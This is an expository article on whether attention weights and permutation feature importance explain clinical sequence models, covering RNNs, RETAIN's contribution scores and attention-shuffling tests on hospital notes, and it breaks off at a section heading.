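# Attention weights and permutation feature importance as explanations of clinical sequence models

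## Clinical sequence models and what an explanation of one can claim

A clinical sequence model takes a patient's visits or measurements in time order and predicts a later outcome, such as heart failure, readmission or death. Researchers train these models on electronic health records. Most are neural networks, with too many learned numbers for anyone to follow the arithmetic. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues argued in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that this is a problem for a clinician who has to accept or reject a prediction before acting on it.

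Developers therefore often attach an explanation, and two kinds are common. Attention weights are numbers inside some of these models that set how much each past visit counts towards one patient's prediction. Permutation feature importance, or permutation importance, is the accuracy a model loses over a group of patients when an analyst shuffles one variable's values among them. People describe both as showing what was "important" to the model, but the word means something different in each case.

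### How a record becomes a sequence

A health record holds codes for the diagnoses, drugs and procedures of each visit, usually with some laboratory results and vital signs. The codes come from long standard lists, such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for diagnoses. MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of American hospital stays, contains more than 15,000 distinct ICD-10 codes, according to a review of 84 studies (Hama, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes*).

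The simplest way to turn a visit into numbers is to list the codes in a fixed order and write a 1 for each code the visit contains and a 0 for each code it doesn't. With four codes (hypertension, type 2 diabetes, atrial fibrillation and the diuretic furosemide), a visit for hypertension alone becomes the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). A later visit with atrial fibrillation and a furosemide prescription becomes (0, 0, 1, 1). Real vectors have thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero, so most models first multiply each vector by a table of learned numbers to get a much shorter one, called an embedding.

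A zero means only that nobody entered the code, so the patient may still have the disease. Clinics record many codes for billing, and Hama and colleagues point out that a single appointment is more likely to produce a code for an acute condition than for a chronic one.

A laboratory value exists only if somebody ordered the test. Developers fill the gaps with the last known value or an average, and sometimes add a yes-or-no column for whether the test took place. That column can itself be informative, since doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. Visits are also unevenly spaced. A patient might have two in one week and then none for a year, but only 35 of the 84 studies included this timing in the model's input.

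Newer models often take single events rather than whole visits as input. In *X-FEMR* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), each event has a code, a numeric value, a text field and a timestamp, and the patients kept for analysis had about 2,400 events on average. Weights over three visits are easy to read when displayed, but with 2,400 events somebody has to decide what to show.

### How a recurrent network turns the sequence into a risk

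A recurrent neural network (RNN) goes through the visits one at a time and carries a summary forward. The summary is a vector, the hidden state. At visit t the network combines the new visit xₜ with the old summary hₜ₋₁:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

W, U and b are learned numbers, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. After the last visit, n, a final step turns the summary into a probability:

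risk = σ(w · hₙ + c)

The parameters w and c are also learned, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training starts with arbitrary values for all the learned parameters and adjusts them until the predicted risks fit the outcomes of thousands of past patients.

In a toy version with a one-number hidden state, suppose hypertension adds 0.3, diabetes 0.2, atrial fibrillation 0.6 and furosemide 0.8, and half of the previous hidden state carries over at each step. A patient has hypertension at the first visit, hypertension and diabetes at the second, and atrial fibrillation and a furosemide prescription at the third. The hidden state goes from 0.29 to 0.57 to 0.93. If the final step is σ(4h − 5), the risk is 22%. If the third visit is moved to the front and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 9%, so the whole difference comes from the order of the visits.

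In the toy example, the hidden state at the third visit also retains some information from the first two. Without those earlier visits, the model would predict a risk of 19% from the same third visit. An attention weight on the third hidden state is therefore partly a weight on the earlier visits.

Old information fades quickly in a network this simple. If each step halves it, about a thousandth is left after ten visits. The two most common refinements, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), replace the fixed rate of forgetting with gates, which are small calculations that set how much of the old summary to keep at each step.

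### What AUC measures

Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome (a case) a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not (a control). Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every case above every control gives 1. Suppose a model gives two cases risks of 22% and 9%, and three controls risks of 15%, 5% and 2%. The case has the higher risk in five of the six case-control pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

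AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged even though the percentages would be badly off. AUC can also make a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent model, StageNet, to predict diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It reached an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 99.5%, but cases were so rare that a model that answered "no" for everybody would be about as accurate. StageNet's area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged patients who really are cases over the possible alarm thresholds, was 0.08. Permutation importance is a drop in performance, so a feature's score depends on which of these measures the analyst chose.

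### Three things an explanation might be claiming

Suppose a screen marks furosemide as important for the patient in the toy example. This can be read as a claim about the model, that this input changed this output. Here the claim is true and easy to check. Deleting the furosemide code and repeating the arithmetic lowers the predicted risk from 22% to 10%. This check uses no other patients and no real outcomes, so the claim could be just as true of a network whose predictions were worthless.

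Another reader might interpret the same mark as a claim about the data, that a furosemide prescription carries information about who later develops heart failure. Checking that claim requires data on many patients and their actual outcomes.

A clinician would most like to have a claim that changing a particular factor would change the patient's outcome. For furosemide, the claim would be that stopping the drug lowers the risk of heart failure, which is nearly the opposite of the truth. Doctors prescribe furosemide to clear excess fluid, which is often a sign that the heart is already working poorly. Epidemiologists call this pattern confounding by indication.

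Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A network may rely on a code that tracked the outcome in the training patients only by chance, so the code affects predictions but carries no information about new patients. Two blood tests may also carry nearly the same information while the network uses only one. Changing the other test doesn't affect the network's output, even though that test is still a good predictor of the outcome.

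In practice, people often read explanations of clinical models as causal. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, reviewed 76 studies that explained models of tabular health records. They found that most of the studies stressed causal reasoning as a use for their explanations, and they warn that separating an association from a causal pathway takes extra care.

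### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. A cardiologist would probably accept a display that highlights the atrial fibrillation visit. If the model relied mostly on how often the patient came in, that display is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful but implausible display may be more useful, because it can expose a fault in the model, such as reliance on an administrative code.

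Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jin and colleagues note that any simple explanation of a complex model must be somewhat unfaithful because it leaves things out. Fan and colleagues require at minimum that explanations demonstrably influence the model's predictions, which can be tested. However, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, observe that typical assessments check only whether the result looks reasonable.

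Even a numerical score can measure an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Huang and colleagues trained a second network to imitate a large record model, scored the events that drove the imitation, and counted what share of them were on a list of clinically validated predictors. The share was about 0.3, which is hard to interpret. If the model relied on billing habits, a faithful explanation would score low, and one that made the model look more clinically sound than it was would score high.

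### One patient or a whole cohort

Explanations also differ in scope. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) uses the usual terms, "local" for an explanation of a single prediction and "global" for an explanation of the model's behaviour as a whole.

A global explanation is not reliably an average of the local ones, and a cohort ranking does not reliably apply to an individual patient. A drug that one patient in a thousand takes may determine that patient's prediction but have little importance across the cohort. Age may rank first for the cohort and still not help explain why two 70-year-olds received different predicted risks.

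Attention maps and permutation importance differ in whether they describe the model or the data, and in whether they apply to one patient or a cohort. An attention map is a claim about how much weight the model gave each visit in one patient's record. This claim doesn't involve the patient's actual outcome, and how much it explains about what drove the prediction has to be tested. Permutation importance is a claim about the data across a cohort, because the analyst scores the predictions against actual outcomes. But it reflects only how one fixed model uses the data, so a good predictor that the model ignores scores zero.

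A network that relies heavily on a column of random numbers illustrates the difference. Shuffling that column in a fresh set of patients changes the individual predictions, but it only replaces one random column with another, so accuracy stays the same apart from chance variation and the permutation score is near zero. An attention map from the same network could give a large weight to a visit because of its random number. Both results would be correct. Averaging the maps over all patients would not remove the difference, because the average is still calculated without outcomes and it ranks visits, whereas permutation importance usually ranks variables.

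A mismatch between attention weights and permutation importance does not prove that either is wrong, and a match is only weak support. The same caution applies to a closer pairing, attention and SHAP, which *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* compares. SHAP scores each variable by its average effect on the prediction over many combinations of the other variables. The two methods agreed on heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate, but disagreed on glucose, white cell count, respiratory rate and temperature. Attention sometimes favoured vital signs that nurses measure often, seemingly because frequent readings give the network more context. The paper treats agreement as strengthening the interpretation and disagreement as no sign of a faulty model. Its view of disagreement seems right, but its view of agreement is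 doubtful, since both methods may rank frequently measured variables highly for different reasons.

### Which models and explanations are in use

RNNs and their relatives made up 56% of the models that Hama and colleagues reviewed, in a search that ended in May 2023. Transformers, which use attention to relate every event in a record to the others instead of going step by step, made up 26%. Transformers have since become more common, at least among models that learn from large stores of unlabelled records. In *A scoping review of self-supervised representation learning for clinical decision making*, Zheng, Bensahla and colleagues (2025) looked at 46 such studies up to April 2024 and counted 43% transformers and 7% RNNs. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) describes two common architectures for large record models, the transformer and Mamba, a newer design that, like an RNN, carries a running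 summary forward. Recurrent models remain competitive on some tasks. Fan and colleagues found that StageNet predicted length of stay correctly 59% of the time and a transformer 24%, though they suspect that the transformer had trained poorly.

It is harder to estimate how often these models come with either explanation. Of Hama and colleagues' 84 studies, 38 offered any explanation. Shiddik (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, found attention in 20% of 70 studies and SHAP in 54%, but that count includes medical imaging. Caterson and colleagues, who deliberately excluded attention, found SHAP in 83% of their studies and feature importance in 14%. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, by contrast, 45 of the 61 studies with explanations used importance rankings and one used attention. These counts of feature importance cover several methods besides permutation,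 so the figure for permutation importance alone could be much lower. Attention is easier to find among models built for diagnosis codes. Hama and colleagues list thirteen such designs that use it, and RETAIN, from 2016, is among the earliest.

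## How attention weights over past visits are computed and read

The recurrent network in the toy example computes risk from the last hidden state alone, so information from an early visit affects the prediction only if it is retained through every later update. Translation software had the same problem with long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) addressed it by keeping the hidden state from every position and having the network learn how much of each to use, a method they called attention. They designed it to improve translation, and for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

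They also displayed the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other. For "European Economic Area", the large weights ran in reverse order because French reverses the order of the words. Anyone who knows both languages can check such a grid. There is no agreed list of the visits that a heart failure prediction should depend on, so an attention map over visits is much harder to check by eye.

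### The standard mechanism

Fiorini, Hajati and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting diabetes second-line therapy initiation in the Australian population*, set out a common clinical version, in which a recurrent network reads a patient's health claims in order. The network produces hidden states h₁ to hₙ, as before. A small scoring function then gives each hidden state a rating e:

eₜ = q · tanh(A hₜ + a)

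Softmax turns the ratings into weights, which are all positive and add up to 1:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The weighted sum of the hidden states, often called the context vector, takes the place of the last hidden state in the final step:

z = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

risk = σ(w · z + c)

A, a and q are learned, like w and c. The training data doesn't label which visits matter, so training adjusts the attention weights only to improve the predictions.

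The hidden states in the toy example were 0.29, 0.57 and 0.93. Suppose the scoring function gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the weighted sum is 0.79. An attention map for this patient would show three bars, with the tallest over the third visit. Because the weights add up to 1, a higher score for one visit lowers the weights of the other two, even if those visits have not changed.

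### Why a weight on visit 3 is not a weight on what happened at visit 3

The mechanism weights hidden states, and each hidden state also carries information from earlier visits, as the toy example showed. In the extreme case of a fourth visit with no recorded codes, the hidden state comes entirely from earlier visits. Half of the previous hidden state carries over, so the fourth is tanh(0.47), or 0.44. If the scoring function gave the fourth position a large weight, the map would highlight an empty visit, but the weight would refer to the atrial fibrillation and furosemide from the third visit.

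Many models read the sequence in both directions, which makes it harder to attribute a weight to a single visit. Bahdanau and colleagues joined a forward and a backward hidden state at each position, so each joined state contains information about the whole sentence, though mostly about nearby words. In a clinical model built this way, a weight on the first visit can partly reflect the last visit.

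In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how similar an LSTM's hidden states are using conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all. Conicity equals 1 if every hidden state points in the same direction. On two text tasks from MIMIC hospital records, it was 0.61 for identifying whether a patient has diabetes and 0.46 for classifying anaemia as acute or chronic. Random vectors of the same length scored 0.02.

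If the hidden states are nearly the same, their weights hardly affect the prediction. If the states were all identical, every possible set of weights would give the same weighted sum and so the same prediction. High conicity is therefore a reason to expect that shuffling the weights will often have little effect, and researchers have tested this directly.

Mohankumar and colleagues also found that, in a model that classified Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11% of the text but received 29% of the attention. A full stop carries no information about a restaurant, but its hidden state can summarise the sentence before it, which they suggest is one likely cause. They reduced the overlap between hidden states by penalising conicity during training, which lowered conicity to 0.08 on the diabetes task and 0.09 on the anaemia task. Accuracy went from 92.3% to 92.0% on diabetes and from 88.5% to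 90.1% on anaemia, so on these two tasks the network did not need such similar hidden states to predict well.

### RETAIN in five steps

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) avoids the problem by applying each attention weight to a vector built only from the codes of one visit. It uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights.

Step 1 turns each visit into an embedding:

vₜ = E xₜ

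E is a learned table with one column per code, and vₜ is the sum of the columns for the codes recorded at visit t.

In step 2, a recurrent network reads the embeddings from the latest visit back to the earliest and produces a hidden state gₜ at each one. A rating and a softmax follow, much as in the standard mechanism:

eₜ = r · gₜ + r₀

α₁, …, αₙ = softmax(e₁, …, eₙ)

In step 3, another recurrent network reads the same embeddings in the same reverse order and produces hidden states hₜ. Each of these yields a whole vector of weights:

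βₜ = tanh(B hₜ + b₀)

Step 4 combines the embeddings, with ⊙ meaning multiplication entry by entry:

z = α₁(β₁ ⊙ v₁) + … + αₙ(βₙ ⊙ vₙ)

Step 5 is the usual final step:

risk = σ(w · z + c)

Each visit has a single positive weight α, and the α values sum to 1 over the visits. The entries of β have no fixed sum and lie between −1 and 1, so β can shrink or reverse the effect of part of an embedding.

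Each entry of β applies to one position in the embedding. The heart failure model had 128 positions, none of which stands for a particular code. All the codes at one visit share the same α and β and differ only in their columns of E. The model therefore doesn't provide a weight for each code, and an analyst has to calculate one. β is easy to misread as a list of weights on codes. For example, *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention* (Kamal, Yin and colleagues, 2020) describes RETAIN as having visit-level and code-level attention.

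### Why the recurrence sits in the attention generator

Choi and colleagues attributed the difficulty of interpreting RNNs to the recurrent weights, which feed past information into the hidden layer. If the vectors being weighted are recurrent, their weighted sum can't be separated into contributions from individual visits. The researchers therefore kept those vectors simple and used recurrence only to generate the attention weights α and β. The order of the visits can affect the prediction only through these weights.

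Kamal and colleagues object that RETAIN's final sum loses the order of events. The sum is the same whatever the order of its terms, but the weights in it depend on the order of the visits. When Choi and colleagues reversed one patient's visits, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. Judged by accuracy, the weights seem to carry as much information about order as a hidden state does on some tasks but not on others.

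Choi and colleagues gave two reasons for reading the record backwards: doctors tend to work from the present to the past, and reading forwards causes computational problems. RETAIN can make a new prediction after every visit, but a network reading forwards would give the first visit the same rating each time, because it would rate that visit before reading any others. To favour recent visits, the ratings would also have to keep rising along the record, which Choi and colleagues considered unstable for long sequences.

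Reading the visits in reverse order is probably not essential. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose in people with diabetes and found no benefit from the reverse order. It concluded that developers should choose the direction to suit the task. *RetainVis* (2018), an interactive version of RETAIN, reads the visits in both directions and also uses the time between them.

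### What the design costs in accuracy

The main test used records from Sutter Health, an American health system, for 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 controls of similar age, sex and location. The models received the diagnosis, drug and procedure codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis date. For controls, this was the diagnosis date of the patient they were matched with. Choi and colleagues held out 15% of the patients for testing.

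| Model | What it does with the visits | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Counts each code over all visits | 0.7900 |
| Feed-forward network | Uses the same counts, with one hidden layer | 0.8256 |
| Plain RNN | Reads visits in order, no attention | 0.8706 |
| RNN with standard attention | Weights the hidden states | 0.8624 |
| RNN with attention from a reverse-order RNN | Weights the hidden states | 0.8717 |
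| RETAIN | Weights the embeddings | 0.8705 |

RETAIN matched the plain RNN. Each of the four recurrent models has a standard deviation of about 0.008, so they can't be ranked reliably from the table. The gap between RETAIN and logistic regression is much larger, but not all of it comes from reading the visits in order, because the feed-forward network used the same order-free counts as logistic regression and still closed a little under half of it.

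On a second task, predicting the diagnoses at the next visit, RETAIN did slightly worse than the plain RNN. The plain RNN's top ten predictions contained 69.1% of the actual diagnoses, against 67.7% for RETAIN and 65.8% for the RNN with standard attention. Choi and colleagues thought RETAIN's interpretability was worth the difference.

RETAIN has done worse in later comparisons. *Incorporating medical code descriptions for diagnosis prediction in healthcare* found that it had the lowest precision and accuracy of the models tested on a heart failure dataset, and suggested that using visit embeddings directly in the final prediction may not work there. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks for Diagnosis Prediction*, measured the share of the next visit's diagnoses that appeared in each model's top 20 predictions. On MIMIC-IV, it was 25% for RETAIN and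 43% for their own model. Doctor AI, a recurrent model without attention, also got 25%, so the design of RETAIN's attention is unlikely to be the main reason for its low score. Patients in MIMIC-IV had 3.6 visits on average, while those in the full Sutter dataset had 54, which gives a model much more history to use.

*Neural-signature methods for structured EHR prediction* lists RETAIN's AUCs in different heart failure studies as 0.951 in British records, 0.822 in a large American dataset and 0.769 in a smaller American sample with diagnosis codes only. The studies differed in population, inputs and definition of heart failure, so the spread in AUC is weak evidence about the model.

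More recent evidence suggests that adding attention to a recurrent model reduces its performance only slightly. Fan and colleagues added an attention layer to StageNet and tested both versions on MIMIC-IV. The AUC went from 0.958 to 0.944 for mortality and from 0.860 to 0.845 for diabetic ketoacidosis, while accuracy on length of stay hardly changed (58.6% and 58.2%). The area under the precision-recall curve for mortality rose from 0.687 to 0.696. They describe this as no harm to performance, although both AUCs fell slightly. Fiorini and colleagues reported a gain of almost ten percentage points in AUC over a recurrent network without attention. Their best model also used pretrained embeddings and the time between claims, so the gain can't be attributed to attention alone.

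### The contribution score

Because the embeddings are plain sums of columns, an analyst can take RETAIN's prediction apart. Call the number that goes into σ the raw output. Putting step 4 into step 5 gives

raw output = c + Σₜ αₜ w · (βₜ ⊙ vₜ)

By step 1, vₜ is the sum of xₜₖ Eₖ over all codes k, where Eₖ is the column for code k and xₜₖ is 1 if the code is present at visit t and 0 if it isn't. So

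raw output = c + Σₜ Σₖ αₜ [w · (βₜ ⊙ Eₖ)] xₜₖ

Each term in the double sum belongs to one code at one visit. That term is the contribution score:

contribution of code k at visit t = αₜ × [w · (βₜ ⊙ Eₖ)] × xₜₖ

The part in square brackets is the code's contribution before the visit weight is applied. It can be positive or negative, and it depends on the visit through β, so the same diagnosis can raise the risk at one visit and lower it at another. For a laboratory value, xₜₖ is the measurement itself.

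The contributions and the constant c add up exactly to the raw output. The standard mechanism lacks this property because its hidden states mix the visits before the weights are applied. The derivation also requires a linear embedding. Choi and colleagues mention that a developer could use a small neural network for step 1, but the split into separate codes would then no longer work.

They demonstrated the method on one patient from the test set. Their claim to interpretability is based on this example alone, although they calculated the AUC on thousands of test patients. The patient had skin problems for some time, then a heart rhythm disorder, heart valve disease and coronary artery disease, and finally heart failure. The skin codes contributed almost nothing and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. A cardiologist would expect this, so the display is plausible. But the example does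 not show that such displays are faithful, or that they would look as sensible for other patients.

### Three visits worked through

Suppose RETAIN gives a patient's three visits weights of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Before weighting, a heart rhythm code at visit 2 contributes 2.0, while at visit 3 a skin code contributes 0.1 and a drug code contributes −0.5. Visit 1 contributes nothing.

| Code | Visit weight | Worth before weighting | Contribution |
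|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm (visit 2) | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Skin (visit 3) | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Drug (visit 3) | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.30 |

The contributions total 0.36. Visit 3 has twice the weight of visit 2, but the largest contribution is at visit 2. The codes at visit 3 together contribute −0.24, so the most heavily weighted visit lowers the predicted risk. Somebody who saw only the visit weights would probably assume that visit 3 raises it.

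Deleting the drug code removes its contribution of −0.30, but it can also change the weights, because the code was an input to the recurrent networks that generate them. If the weights become 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, and β stays the same to keep the arithmetic simple, the rhythm code contributes 1.00 and the skin code 0.04, for a total of 1.04. The total has risen by 0.68, more than twice the rise of 0.30, to 0.66, that would come from removing the drug code's contribution alone. If the constant c is −2, the predicted risk goes from 16% to 28%, compared with 21% if the weights had not changed.

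The missing 0.38 comes from the codes that stayed in the record. Their contributions changed because their weights did. In general, when someone deletes a code,

change in total = −(contribution of the deleted code) + (changes in the contributions of the remaining codes)

The contribution score gives only the first term because it holds α and β fixed. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, treating the two sets of weights "as the attention of doctors". The score is a reasonable way to explain a prediction the model has already made, but it does not show what the model would have predicted without the drug.

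The second term can outweigh the first. If the weights had moved to 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 instead, the total after the deletion would have been 0.24, and removing a code with a negative contribution would have lowered the predicted risk.

Something similar happens in the real model. When Choi and colleagues added two heart-rhythm drugs to their example patient's record, the contributions of the existing heart codes shrank. But we can't tell from one patient how large the effect usually is.

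Yu and colleagues give a rough indication of how closely the weights track each input's effect on the prediction. They deleted diagnoses from MIMIC-III records and correlated the change in the prediction with the weight the explanation had given each diagnosis. The correlation was 0.19 for RETAIN. For Dipole, which reads visits in both directions and weights whole visits, they deleted visits instead of single diagnoses and found a correlation of 0.30.

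These numbers are low, but they should be read with some caution. Yu and colleagues were promoting their own model, which scored 0.59. The measure is also easy to inflate. One variant of their model scored 0.74, apparently because it put all its weight on one group of diagnoses for most patients. A low correlation also doesn't show how much of the mismatch came from shifting attention. Still, a reader who takes RETAIN's weights as a guide to what would happen without a diagnosis will often be wrong, at least on data like these.

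### What a weight alone leaves out

The sign of a contribution score shows whether a visit raised or lowered the predicted risk. Many clinical models provide only attention weights, which softmax makes positive in either case.

Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models*, used an LSTM with attention to predict deaths in intensive care. They weighted the input variables at each hour, whereas the weights in the attention maps they adapted from Kaji and colleagues add up to 1 over the hours. Oxygen saturation had the largest weight for two patients with similar heart conditions. One patient's saturation was low for an hour and then recovered, and that patient survived. The other's did not improve, and that patient died. Gandin and colleagues list as a limitation that the weights don't show whether a measurement points to a better or worse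 outcome, so a reader has to look at the measurements as well. They also found a correlation of 0.61 between the weights and the coefficients of a logistic regression, but only after dropping the plus and minus signs from the coefficients.

Kamal and colleagues define the "contribution" of a pair of events as the product of two attention weights. Because the weights are positive, their product is too, so it could not mark a pair of events as protective. This score shares a name with RETAIN's contribution score but leaves out everything in the square brackets.

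Weights are also hard to compare between patients with different numbers of visits. With three visits the average weight is 0.33, so a weight of 0.30 is slightly below average. With 50 visits the average is 0.02, so the same weight is 15 times the average. An analyst can correct for this by multiplying each weight by the patient's number of visits, which makes the average 1 for every patient.

That correction still leaves out how strongly the network rated the visits overall, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the softmax output. If a patient's three visits are all rated −2, each gets a weight of 0.33, the same as if they were all rated 5. A patient with nothing relevant in the record still has weights that add up to 1, and one visit will usually have the tallest bar.

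Finally, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the weight α shows which visit is influential "but not why", and they introduced the contribution score partly to fill that gap. The score shows which codes contributed, but it doesn't explain why visit 2 has a weight of 0.30. That weight comes from a recurrent network that also processes the later visits and is no easier to follow than the RNN that RETAIN was meant to replace.

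## Whether changing the attention changes the prediction

Analysts who read an attention map or compute RETAIN's contribution score accept the weights as they are. They can test the weights by changing them inside the trained network, leaving everything else alone, and recording how far the prediction moves. Suppose a map puts most of the weight on a patient's third visit, but the network would have predicted the same risk with most of the weight on the first. The map is then a poor explanation of that risk, even if it looks sensible.

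Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether changing the attention weights changes the prediction and concluded that it mostly does not. Other researchers disputed this conclusion the same year. Nearly all the evidence comes from text, including two datasets of hospital discharge summaries that both sides used.

### Three tests on discharge summaries

The summaries come from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. The two tasks, which Mohankumar and colleagues also used, are detecting a diabetes code and telling acute from chronic anaemia. The summaries average about 1,900 words for the diabetes task and 2,200 for the anaemia task. An LSTM processes each summary in both directions, and the standard attention mechanism assigns a weight to each word's hidden state.

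The first test compares attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which is how fast the prediction changes as the input for that word changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The other is leave-one-out: delete the word, run the network again and record the change in the prediction. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each summary by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

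τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means the two rankings agree on about 70% of pairs. For diabetes, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.47 in the negative class and 0.38 in the positive class. For anaemia, it was 0.42 and 0.43, and leave-one-out gave similar figures on both tasks. Jain and Wallace called these correlations modest. They were statistically significant in every summary, but even a weak correlation is significant when it is computed over 2,000 words.

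They repeated the test with a simpler network that builds each word's vector from that word alone. The correlation with gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. Their explanation is that the recurrent network weights hidden states that can depend on every word, while the map shows each weight against a single word.

The second test, attention shuffling, moves the attention weights to random positions, keeps the hidden states fixed, and reruns the final step to get a new prediction. Jain and Wallace did this 100 times for each text and took the median change in the prediction. Permutation importance has a similar name but shuffles the data instead of the weights.

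The toy patient with three visits had hidden states of 0.29, 0.57 and 0.93 and attention weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With the final step σ(4z − 5), the risk is 14%. The six ways to assign the three weights to the visits give risks from 3% to 14%, with a median change of about 7 percentage points. If the hidden states had been 0.78, 0.80 and 0.79 instead, any set of attention weights would have given a risk of 13% to 14%.

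In the third test, a computer searches for weights that differ as much as possible from the originals but change the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. Jain and Wallace called these adversarial weights. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m)

Here m is the average of the two sets, and KL(α ‖ m) is the sum of αₜ ln(αₜ / mₜ) over all positions. The divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical and 0.69 when no position has nonzero weight in both.

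Such alternatives are easy to find in the toy example. Weights of 0.23, 0 and 0.77 also give a risk of 14%, with no weight on the second visit. So do weights of 0, 0.40 and 0.60, which put no weight on the first.

Across their datasets, Jain and Wallace found many texts in which one word had a large attention weight but shuffling the weights hardly changed the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged, and the divergence often came close to its maximum. In one negative film review, the network had put its largest weight on "waste". The search moved that weight to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

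### Why diabetes was an exception

Shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a great deal for summaries in the positive class of the diabetes task. The search could move the weights far without changing the output for the negative class, but not for the positive class. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words almost determine the class when they are present, so the prediction drops when those words lose their weight. These words presumably include "diabetic".

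Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, later found a more extreme version of the same result. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged summaries that are positive with the share of positive summaries that the network flags. Every change they made to the weights of a trained diabetes network reduced its F1 to 0, so it no longer identified any positive summary correctly. With equal weights, each word in a summary of 1,858 words gets a weight of about 0.0005, which is probably too small for one decisive word to affect the prediction.

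This exception may not extend to risk prediction. A discharge summary often names the patient's diagnoses, so the network only has to find the right words. But no single word or code in a record shows whether the patient will develop heart failure next year.

The diabetes task also shows a weakness in the first test. Attention had its clearest effect on predictions in the positive class, but that class had the lower correlation with gradients, 0.38 against 0.47. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, so the order of a thousand irrelevant words can affect it more than the order of the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words may add noise, and that agreement could be strong for the top few words only. They answered that noise should have lowered the correlations for the simpler network too. That is a fair reply to the claim that noise fully explains the low correlations,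 but τ is still a poor measure of whether the most heavily weighted words are the right ones.

### Five prediction tasks on clinical notes

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the tests on tasks closer to clinical risk prediction. Three tasks used notes from MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 acute-care conditions a patient had. The other two used records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications of the surgery.

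They also replaced the trained LSTM's attention weights with weights from a much simpler model, a logistic regression fitted to the words in the notes. They took the absolute value of each word's coefficient and turned these values into weights with softmax. The table gives the AUC for each version.

| Task | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | Same LSTM with regression weights | Logistic regression alone |
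|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Acute conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Attention raised the AUC by about 10 points on average, though only to the level of logistic regression. The network therefore predicts better with an attention mechanism when it reads thousands of words, but the particular weights matter less. Replacing them lowered the AUC by 1 to 5 points on four tasks and raised it by 2 on the knee task, where the test set had only 48 patients with complications.

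Jain and colleagues describe the loss as insignificant on most tasks, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year and from 0.58 to 0.48 for acute conditions. When they used the regression weights from the start of training, the LSTM could adapt to them, and its AUC was within 3 points of the original on every task. The regression weights often differed considerably from the learned attention weights, so models with very different attention maps could predict almost equally well.

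The correlations with gradients were weak here too, with means from 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the simple network. Most predictions stayed the same under shuffled or adversarial attention weights. This was also true of the simple network, so a high correlation with gradients does not guarantee that only one attention map produces a given prediction.

### The reply

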